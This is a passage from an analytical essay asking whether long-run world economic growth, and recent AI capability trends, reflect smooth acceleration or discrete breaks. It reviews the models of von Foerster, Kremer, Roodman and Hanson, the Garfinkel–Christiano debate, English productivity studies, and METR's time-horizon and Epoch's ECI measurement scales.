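and away from the kink, a suitable choice of h makes it zero. So whether smooth growth is accelerating depends on the scale, but the presence of a true kink does not.

This matters most when the unit of measurement has no natural meaning. A dollar of output has a fairly clear meaning, but the size of a point on an AI ability scale depends partly on the statistical model used to build the scale. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). If that relationship were exact, a kink in either the score or the log time horizon would appear in the other on the same date, with the same ratio between the slopes before and after it.

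Agreement between the two measures would not prove a real break, because both scales may have changed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared fault in measurement could explain why both accelerated in 2024. The argument about slopes requires one smooth scale for the whole record. If testers switch to a different kind of task on some date, the conversion from ability to score can change abruptly, creating a kink or canceling one.

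Real data are also limited because a smooth scale that bends sharply enough between two measurements looks the same as a kinked one. When the scale is arbitrary, even the gap between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gentle change of scale can remove much of it. The evidence for a break then has to come mainly from measurements close to the date of the break.

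## World output read as continuous acceleration

On the continuous reading of economic history, a single feedback loop has driven growth since prehistory, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions were bumps on one accelerating path. The first statistical case for this view used population figures because output figures did not yet go back far enough.

### The population curve of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot suggested that a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive because people can communicate and cooperate, whereas flies in a bottle compete for food and multiply more slowly as their numbers rise. The researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of population and fitted the resulting hyperbola to 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years.

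Roodman points out that hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, makes sense only if people affect one another's growth. If two populations each grow exponentially by 1 percent a year, their total also grows by 1 percent, even if they never meet. Under hyperbolic growth, two populations grow faster once they merge.

The fitted curve was

population = 179 billion / T^0.99

where T is the number of years left until late 2026. The feedback exponent B is 1/0.99, or about 1, so the growth rate is proportional to population and each doubling takes half the time that remains. The curve typically missed the estimates by 7 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the implied doubling times as five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

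The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to limit population growth themselves before finite resources did. But the curve still gives a forecast for every year, and the table compares its forecasts with the population figures that Roodman later compiled. Population is in billions, and growth is the percentage increase over the following year.

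| Year | Curve | Actual | Curve's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.44 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.27 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.08 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.87 | 6.4 | 1.2 |

For three decades the forecast of population size looked accurate. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in 1968, and was well below the curve's by 1980. But population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s, and that lead hid the slowdown for years. By 2019 the curve had reached 24.8 billion, while the actual population was 7.6 billion.

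Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Changing the end date can repair the fit for a while. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with an end date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation in 1993. He combined Malthus's idea that population grows until income falls back to subsistence with the idea that a larger population makes more discoveries, which everyone can then use.

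A simple version of the argument starts with output Y, technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. If income per person always returns to a subsistence level c, then Y/P = c, which gives

P = (A/c)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α = 0.5, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 2 percent more people. If every person is equally likely to come up with an improvement, technology grows at a rate m·P, where m is a constant, and population grows at the rate

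m·P/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

To test the idea, Kremer calculated the average growth rate between each population estimate and the next, and regressed it on the population at the start of the interval. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, from data ending in 1960, and at 1.03 in another version. Both estimates are close to the simple theory's prediction, but stopping in 1960 leaves out the worldwide fall in births, when the theory does worst.

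Kremer's population data go back a million years. The three oldest figures come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, who put the population at 125,000 a million years ago, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For 10,000 BCE to 1900, Kremer relied on a historical atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who described their early figures as hypothetical. Compilers of population estimates have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the fact that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent is weak evidence that they are accurate.

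Errors in these figures could hardly overturn the finding that growth sped up. Even if the usual estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE is ten times too high or too low, population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year over the next ten thousand years, compared with about 0.5 percent in the eighteenth century. Errors in individual estimates matter much more for the shape of the acceleration.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

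If a plague kills a third of the population, growth has to restart from the lower level. On Kremer's theory, it will also be slower because fewer people are left to have ideas, so one plague can delay all later growth. A fixed curve with independent errors leaves out this delay because it treats the low count as an error that doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

Kremer's regression partly deals with this, because each interval starts from the measured population. But it adds a single error to each interval, whatever its length, and the errors for two five-year intervals do not combine into the error it assumes for one ten-year interval. The gaps between Roodman's measurements range from nine years to 5,000.

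Roodman therefore models output as a process that random shocks hit continuously. In the notation used earlier for the hyperbola, his equation is

dy = (a·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + σ·y^(1+B/2)·dW

The term with a represents the feedback from output to growth. The constant δ allows for steady depreciation, σ sets the size of the shocks, and dW is a random step whose variance equals the length of time dt. He estimates a, B, δ and σ.

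He chose the odd-looking exponent on the shock term for convenience. With it, the substitution x = y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists use for interest rates, and an exact formula gives the distribution of output at any later date. He applies the formula to each pair of neighbouring measurements and picks the parameters that make the whole series most probable. In simulated histories with a known B of 0.55, his estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. But the same exponent governs both the feedback and the shocks, so the model may misjudge how random history is.

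His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each. He gives the oldest measurements a third of the weight of modern ones. The results depend on where the series starts and how often he samples it after 1950.

| First year of data | Measurements after 1950 | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 |
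| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

The explosion year is the year by which output becomes infinite in half of the simulated futures that start from 2019. Roodman mildly prefers the last row because it leaves out the time before language, when ideas spread differently, and reduces the influence of short booms and recessions. Its 95 percent range is 16 years either side of 2047, assuming the model is right. He posted the technical paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but the text is still dated June 2020 and the data end in 2019, so 2047 is not an updated forecast.

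The date is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. Lowering every measurement by its estimated margin of error, which is largest for the oldest data, moves the date to 2050, and raising them all moves it to 2043.

### What the fit tests

Roodman's most striking result is that actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories his model simulates from 10,000 BCE. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because he fitted the model to the same series and the simulated histories vary widely. Of the twenty he plots, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE.

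Roodman's percentile check is stricter, because he fits the model only to the data before each measurement. With data up to 1700, the actual output of 1820 is at the 95th percentile. The values for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier fast growth. The last four values, since 1990, are all at low percentiles. If the model were right and the 14 results independent, three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere in the series about 1 percent of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

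Roodman formally rejects only one alternative, exponential growth at a constant average rate. He does not fit a piecewise-exponential model or compare his process with Hanson's sequence of eras. As with the six technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied, a positive B is therefore strong evidence that growth has sped up, but not that it did so smoothly. In all four fits, Roodman finds that neighbouring percentiles are correlated, which his model does not allow. This counts against his particular smooth process, though one with longer-lasting shocks might pass this test.

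His best-known chart has a similar limitation. Both axes are logarithmic, with time measured backwards from 2047, and the two revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. But output doubled more than 15 times over the period, so even a twofold error takes up only about a fifteenth of the chart's height.

The smooth total also combines population and income per person, which have very different histories. From 10,000 BCE to 1820, population grew 260-fold while income per person less than doubled. From 1820 to 2019, population grew sevenfold and income per person almost fourteenfold. Roodman's model does badly when he fits it to income per person alone, and half of the simulated histories explode before 6800 BCE. He attributes the high estimate of B in that fit to how suddenly income took off.

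### Nielsen's case against any takeoff

Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, denies that there was a takeoff. Under hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the reciprocal of output, 1/y, falls in a straight line. Nielsen finds such a line in world output and concludes that the three stages of Oded Galor's growth theory (stagnation, transition and sustained growth) do not exist. On this view, the only departure from the line is a recent turn to slower growth. Nielsen makes the same claim for individual regions.

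World output grew by about 0.5 percent a year between 1700 and 1820 and by 2.1 percent a year between 1870 and 1913. Average output was about three times as high in the later period, so a hyperbola with B = 1, in which the growth rate is proportional to output, accounts for most of the increase in the growth rate without a sudden break.

But the data are too sparse to show that no break occurred. Roodman's series has only two output figures between 1700 and 1913, for 1820 and 1870. A hyperbola through the 1700 and 1913 figures comes within 11 percent of those two, but a kinked line could too. The same hyperbola reaches infinity around 1949, so output had to turn onto a slower path by then under any economic conditions. The reciprocal scale also squeezes everything after 1950 into the bottom 8 percent of a chart that starts in 1700.

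The regional evidence is weaker still. Maddison assumed that income per person in Asia and Africa was constant before 1820, so his data cannot show an earlier takeoff in income there. Roodman considered testing his model on separate continents but judged the data inadequate. He found only seven population estimates for the Americas before European contact. Studying Eurasia alone changes little because it dominates the world total.

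### Growth since 1960

The main evidence against continuous acceleration is that growth has stopped accelerating. The next table uses Roodman's data, and its last column shows the growth rate that a·y^B, the feedback term in his preferred fit, gives for each period's actual output. All figures are percentages per year, measured as slopes on a logarithmic scale.

| Period | Population | Output | Output, from the fitted feedback |
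|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 1973–2019 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Output grew faster than the fitted feedback implies in every period from 1820 to 1973, then slower for almost half a century. These two long runs of errors suggest that the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Fast growth just after the Second World War makes the later slowdown look larger, but growth since 1973 has also been well below what the model implies for an economy of that size. For 2019, the fitted feedback alone implies growth of about 7 percent, while actual growth was 2.9 percent.

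Doubling times show the same change. The last seven doublings of output, ending in 2019, took about 100, 33, 32, 26, 15, 23 and 19 years, in chronological order. With B at 0.55, each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the 15-year doubling that ended in the late 1970s should have been followed by doublings of 10 and 7 years.

The predicted date of the explosion also moved later as data were added. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, his median explosion year was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. With an alternative output series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, the median year was 2022, which has passed.

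Nielsen (2015), in *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth*, accepts that the hyperbola no longer holds. The growth rate of world output has been falling towards a constant, so growth is now close to exponential. This account has two regimes, with the change between them in the twentieth century instead of at the Industrial Revolution.

### Replies to the slowdown

One defence of continuous acceleration is that the recent slow decades are bad luck. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that this one may be only a century-long pause. The first millennium CE is a good precedent. In his figures, output grew about a third as fast then as in the millennium before, and growth later recovered. But output increased by only about half during that slowdown, whereas it has more than quadrupled since 1973, so a feedback that depends on the size of the economy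 has had far more growth in which to reappear this time.

The model also makes it too easy to explain slow growth as bad luck. Its fitted parameters imply random shocks to yearly growth with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in 1950 and 10 in 2019. Shocks that large would have pushed growth below −0.7 percent or above 7.3 percent in more than half of all years since 1950, but in Roodman's data growth never left that range. The model's forecasts also depend on the current level of output but not on its recent growth rate, so the model treats each slow decade as a separate chance event and again forecasts growth of about 7 percent for the next year.

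A better explanation of the slowdown is that higher income stopped leading to more surviving children, which broke Kremer's loop. Average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s while incomes rose. Roodman cites Galor's explanation that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI might restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

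If the feedback that drove acceleration changed around 1960, the continuous account can still describe growth before then, but extending its curve past that date is a mistake. The full history then needs at least one break. Whether acceleration resumes depends on a new mechanism, about which the old data contain very little information.

Roodman replies that steady growth needs explaining too. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth settles at a constant rate because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. If some output also goes into improving technology, growth speeds up. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If investment rises in line with output, each input then grows by 4 units instead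 of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

Population growth does not obviously explain the steadiness either. American income per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, although population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. These are good reasons not to treat constant growth as a law, but they do not make an explosion in 2047 more likely. A model can have feedback too weak to cause an explosion, and world output over the past half-century looks more like that.

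Roodman takes the model's forecast of infinite output as a sign of instability, and thinks the model omits something that becomes important as output grows. In one simulation, he adds a stock of natural resources that renews slowly and that production uses up. Output takes off as before, then collapses when the resources run out. In his view, the world economy could boom, most plausibly because of AI, or crash. This prediction is much harder to test than a specific date, because almost any dramatic change would fit it. Only steady growth lasting more than a century would count against it.

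## World output read as a sequence of growth eras

Economic history may instead consist of a few long eras, each with its own growth rate, and transitions between them. Historians have often divided it into hunting, then farming, then industry. Hanson knew of no earlier attempt to formally fit such a model, and Roodman credits him as the first to study output instead of population over so long a period.

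### Two million years in 54 numbers

Hanson took most of his output figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had calculated the early ones from population. De Long assumed that income per person in poor populations is linearly related to population growth. De Long's ancient output figures are therefore mostly converted population figures.

De Long, like Kremer, used Deevey's estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The second estimate applied to any time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, and he dated it to the midpoint. His series has 54 values, and only two of them cover the first 99 percent of the period.

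The hunting era's growth rate follows almost directly from its endpoints. Growth from 10,000 people to the usual estimate of 4 million in 10,000 BCE is 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years. With Deevey's three discarded estimates included, growth looks like it accelerates. The doubling times from each estimate to the next, and then to the 4 million of 10,000 BCE, are about 233,000, 158,000 and 58,000 years, although a 20 percent error in his last estimate could account for the shortest time. Whether the longest era in the model looks exponential therefore depends largely on which guesses the modeller uses.

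### Four exponentials or three

Hanson first modeled world output as the sum of four exponentials. He then used the CES formula to combine three exponentials, with a higher k making a transition sharper. Both versions have eight free parameters. In the table, an era starts when its term becomes the largest.

| Era | Doubling time, sum | Start, sum | Doubling time, CES | Start, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
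| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The estimated k is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, the middle 80 percent of the rise in the growth rate takes about 2,400 years in the first change and about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, in the second. The CES version, which Hanson prefers, therefore implies that growth has been accelerating smoothly for two centuries and will continue to for two more. For the only transition with decent data, his model of separate eras describes gradual acceleration with an eventual limit on the growth rate.

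Hanson's average error was 1.8 percent for the sum and 1.7 percent for the CES version, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola. He does not explain how he calculated these percentages, so they are mainly useful for comparing the curves. He did not adjust for the extra parameters, but a gap this large would probably remain if he had. The hyperbola was easy to beat, though, because it reached infinity in 2004. With a feedback exponent of 1, it would have output rising 3.5-fold during the 1990s, when real output was taking more than twenty years to double. A hyperbola with random shocks, like Roodman's, would be a fairer test.

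The CES version has 8.5 percent less squared error than the other version with eras, which would lower AIC by about 5 points if the errors were independent. But Hanson attributes most of the errors to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they are not independent, and the data barely favour either version.

Hanson also refitted both models to data ending in 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the start of the industrial era in 2060. The sum's result is impressive, although Hanson chose the number of terms after seeing the whole series. Both versions have done worse since publication. From 2000 to 2019, the sum implies about 2.4-fold growth and the CES version 2.7-fold, while output in Roodman's figures doubled.

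### The forecast of another era

Hanson asks how fast a further era would grow if it resembled the earlier ones. In the CES version, the farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grows 144 times as fast as the farming one. He takes a third ratio from animal evolution. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew roughly 150 times as fast. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for a further era.

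Three similar ratios are weaker evidence than they look. If they are random draws from a lognormal distribution, the 95 percent range for the next doubling time runs from three and a half days to seven weeks. One of the ratios relies on brain size, which Hanson acknowledges is not economic output. With only the two economic transitions, the range runs from about an hour and a half to seven years, which includes the possibility of no speed-up.

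The 6.3-year doubling time, which the CES version predicts for the end of the transition, is also doubtful because the world economy has never doubled that quickly. The sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, gives a next doubling time of between about three weeks and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had given a range of one month to four years.

His dates for the next transition are no firmer. If each era lasts until output has doubled about as many times as in earlier eras, the CES version puts the transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Hanson gets later dates from brain evolution (2072) or by counting the doublings of each era's own term instead of total output (2067, 2075 or 2120). A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* objects that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most readers will die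 before anyone can check it.

Roodman objects to the theory too. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies, oddly, that every later revolution was already under way at the start but too small to notice. The industrial term made up half of world output in 1903. If it had always doubled every 15 years, it would have been smaller than a single subsistence farmer's income at some point in the fifteenth century. Hanson suggests a more plausible mechanism, in which a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But his equations do not include this mechanism, so they can't predict when it will operate.

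### What the data before 1500 can support

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* mainly criticizes the hyperbolic growth model, but much of its criticism applies to any model of the distant past. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The various long-run datasets also don't independently confirm one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that Angus Maddison, like Kremer, relied heavily on the atlas by McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500.

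Population estimates are uncertain even for the best-documented ancient societies. Serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty, according to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post on the historian's blog Book and Sword. The post adds that works such as the McEvedy and Jones atlas tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to match. If so, an exponential curve fits the farming-era data well partly because the atlas makers assumed exponential growth.

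Garfinkel regressed population growth on population, as Kremer had, but used only data up to 1700. The confidence interval for the feedback exponent B was then roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. When he added later data, B did not become significantly positive until about 1750. B became significantly positive earlier when he gave long intervals more weight, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

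A single jump in the growth rate is enough to produce a positive B. In Garfinkel's example, a population does not grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2 percent a year, and the regression still gives a B significantly above zero.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended continuous acceleration in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, preferred to compare two long periods. If the population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for year 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much more believable. Christiano accepted that errors this large are plausible and that the comparison then gives little evidence of whether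 growth sped up.

### Evidence from archaeology and genetics

Garfinkel also looked for data that do not depend on the atlas. Archaeologists can estimate a region's past population by counting the remains, such as charcoal and human bones, dated to each period and correcting for those that have decayed. Most of the resulting graphs show a large burst of growth within a few thousand years, often followed by a flat or falling population. The researchers usually attribute the burst to intensive farming, which began at different times in different regions.

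Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique, because it suggests that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations. Christiano was less convinced, arguing that when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, so a sudden increase in remains may not reflect a sudden increase in population. He had also fitted curves to simulated growth with random shocks, and found that two unrelated exponentials often seemed to fit well even though the underlying process was continuous. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are nearly useless for the question.

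Genetic data are probably worse. Another commenter pointed out that geneticists estimate an "effective" population size, which can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one tribe replaces another. Garfinkel thought this objection was most likely right. It probably also applies to Hanson's starting figure of 10,000 people, which came from genetic evidence.

### B = 1 or B > 0

Garfinkel had defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive B, including his own estimate of 0.55, implies a singularity. If the critique only rejects B = 1, he wrote, a better title would have been "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism.

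The regression that stops in 1700 gives an interval for B of −0.2 to 0.5. This rules out B = 1, so Kremer's simple theory fits poorly. It does not rule out exponential growth, and the upper end almost reaches Roodman's estimate. Garfinkel later said he would call accurate premodern data consistent with the hypothesis if B was not significantly below 0.5, and the result is borderline by that standard. His regression also used independent errors, whereas Roodman's model lets shocks accumulate. The premodern figures are therefore evidence against strong feedback, but they cannot distinguish weak feedback from none.

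With so little to learn from the data, both sides relied on what they already found plausible. Christiano thought a model with three exponentials should start at a disadvantage because it has more parameters to get right. He also thought it fits the years after 1500 terribly, and Hanson's need for a fourth term or a very gradual transition supports that view. Garfinkel replied that a change of regime need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that even the figures after 1500 are rough. He recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

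Garfinkel leans towards a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, mostly because of qualitative history. Preindustrial economies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and most of the key inventions came from Britain, although China had about thirty times as many people. Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, but concedes that historians' explanations of why are never fully satisfying. He makes a reasonable case for a transition lasting centuries, which is also roughly what Hanson's CES version describes.

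### How much the choice matters for the future

Roodman doubts that a history of eras is any more reassuring than a hyperbola. If each transition leads to a much faster one, the era after Hanson's next one could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the hyperbola to argue that this century could be exceptionally important, takes a similar view in *A note on historical economic growth*. If better data ruled out continuous acceleration, he would still expect a replacement forecast to give a good chance of explosive growth this century, though he would consider his overall case somewhat weaker. He admits there is no strong reason for eras to follow a regular pattern.

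Garfinkel agrees that, given two past transitions, the probability of at least one more at some point is above 50 percent. But the chance of one in any given century depends heavily on how we count opportunities. If we count by time, two transitions in 12,000 years make a new one about 2 percent likely per century. If we count by doublings of output, as Christiano suggests, there have been two transitions in about 15 doublings. At 20 years per doubling, a century contains five doublings, which makes a new transition nearly 50 percent likely. Two events are too few to show which way of counting is right, and this choice affects the forecast more than whether past growth was smooth or came in eras.

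### English productivity since 1250

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity in each decade from 1250 to 1860. They worked from wages and population, which are among the best-measured economic series over so long a period. Because land is fixed, wages fall as the workforce grows. In the simplest version of their model,

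w = φ + a − α·l

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the workforce, a the logarithm of productivity and φ a constant. Once α is known, wages and population give productivity.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α by comparing wages and population before and after the Black Death, in the 1340s and 1360s. Their estimate of 0.70 means that halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent if productivity stays the same. Over the next three centuries, population and wages moved up and down along almost the same curve, and in 1630 both were close to their 1300 levels. After that, wages and population rose together, which requires higher productivity.

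They then allowed two breaks in average productivity growth. They fixed one in 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the other from the data, with possible dates from 1550 to 1800. The most probable date was 1600. In the simplest model, this break had a 59 percent probability of falling before 1640 and a 73 percent probability of falling before 1680. The table gives average productivity growth in percent per decade, with 95 percent ranges.

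| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital and population dynamics | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| Land also becomes less important | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

The last row is the preferred version. Steam engines let coal replace animal feed and firewood, so the economy depended less on land. English and Welsh coal use rose from 84 petajoules in 1700 to 1,689 in 1850. Once Bouscasse and colleagues allowed for this, most of the apparent jump in productivity after 1810 disappeared, and the ranges for the periods before and after 1810 overlap. Output growth still rose sharply, but a large part of the rise came from the falling importance of land.

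The later break is also less certain than the earlier one because its date has changed between drafts. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) dated it to 1810, the 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues to between 1760 and 1770, and the published version to 1810 again. All three dated the start of growth to 1600.

Bouscasse and colleagues did not fit a model of smooth acceleration, so even the break in 1600 may have been gradual. In their simplest version, productivity grew by 3.2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810, which could be gradual acceleration. Their estimate of zero growth before 1600 does not refute Kremer either. His population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500, well within their range for that period. The paper is strong evidence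 that English growth began long before the Industrial Revolution, but much weaker evidence about how suddenly it began.

### Whether British growth broke or bent

Studies of output also find more than one acceleration. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, analysed annual estimates from 1270 to 1913 and concluded that output follows straight trend lines with occasional changes of slope. Trend growth in output per person was zero until the 1660s, then accelerated once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. The first acceleration came about sixty years after the one in productivity. The dates are compatible because higher productivity first led to a larger population, which held wages down.

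Some of the same researchers had earlier used a more flexible trend. In *Trends and Cycles in British Industrial Production, 1700–1913*, Crafts, Leybourne and Mills (1989) built a new index of industrial output and separated its trend from its cycles with a Kalman filter, which updates the estimated trend with each new observation. Such a trend can bend a little every year, whereas a trend made of straight segments can change slope only at breaks. The shape of the estimated acceleration therefore depends partly on the method, and a fair comparison would have to score both kinds of trend on the same data.

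Crafts has since described the Industrial Revolution as a gradual acceleration in labour productivity, and says that most economic historians now agree. A gradual acceleration overall is compatible with sharper changes in individual industries. Pereira (2010) tested British industries separately for structural breaks and found that growth accelerated in most of them, not only in cotton and iron. If those industries changed pace at different times, growth in total output would have risen gradually.

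Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, argues in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown in total output, because most of the economy was farming. A change can therefore begin long before it becomes visible in total output.

### From one country to the world

A break in England is poor evidence of a break in world output at the same date. Suppose England produced 2 percent of world output in 1600 and its growth rate suddenly rose by half a percentage point. World growth would have risen by 0.01 percentage points, far too little to detect in any premodern series. Growth sped up later in other countries, and in several with long productivity records, the decisive rise came only in the twentieth century, mostly around the Second World War. Many national breaks spread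 over three centuries add up to a smooth acceleration in world output.

The English evidence does support the mechanism behind Hanson's model, in which a small part of the economy grows faster for a long time before it affects the total. Christiano favours continuous acceleration, but he also thinks apparent breaks in world growth would arise this way.

A sudden change in the world series would require several large regions to speed up at about the same time. The best candidate before 1800 is the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in Europe and Asia. Garfinkel describes it as a probable major cause of the population growth that followed, but regards it as a fluke that obscures the underlying growth pattern. New crops also provide only a one-time increase in the number of people the land can support, so their arrival would be closer to a level jump, spread over generations,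 than to the start of a new era.

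## Have AI capabilities broken from their trend?

The debate over whether AI progress has broken from its trend since 2023 relies mainly on two scales, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the two scales work

METR starts with 228 self-contained tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and works out how long each one takes a human expert. METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it had no valid times for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

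p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the probability that the model succeeds, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon. The horizon is not a sharp boundary. GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

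The ECI combines many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. Its statistical model assigns each AI an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts scores from the difference between the two. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI can draw on far more tests than the time horizon can, but a point on it is harder to interpret than an hour of human work.

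A straight line on the ECI, or on the logarithm of the time horizon, counts as steady progress.

### The doubling time since March 2025

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Either a smooth acceleration or a kink during 2024 could produce this sequence. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days for the whole record and 131 days from 2023 onward.

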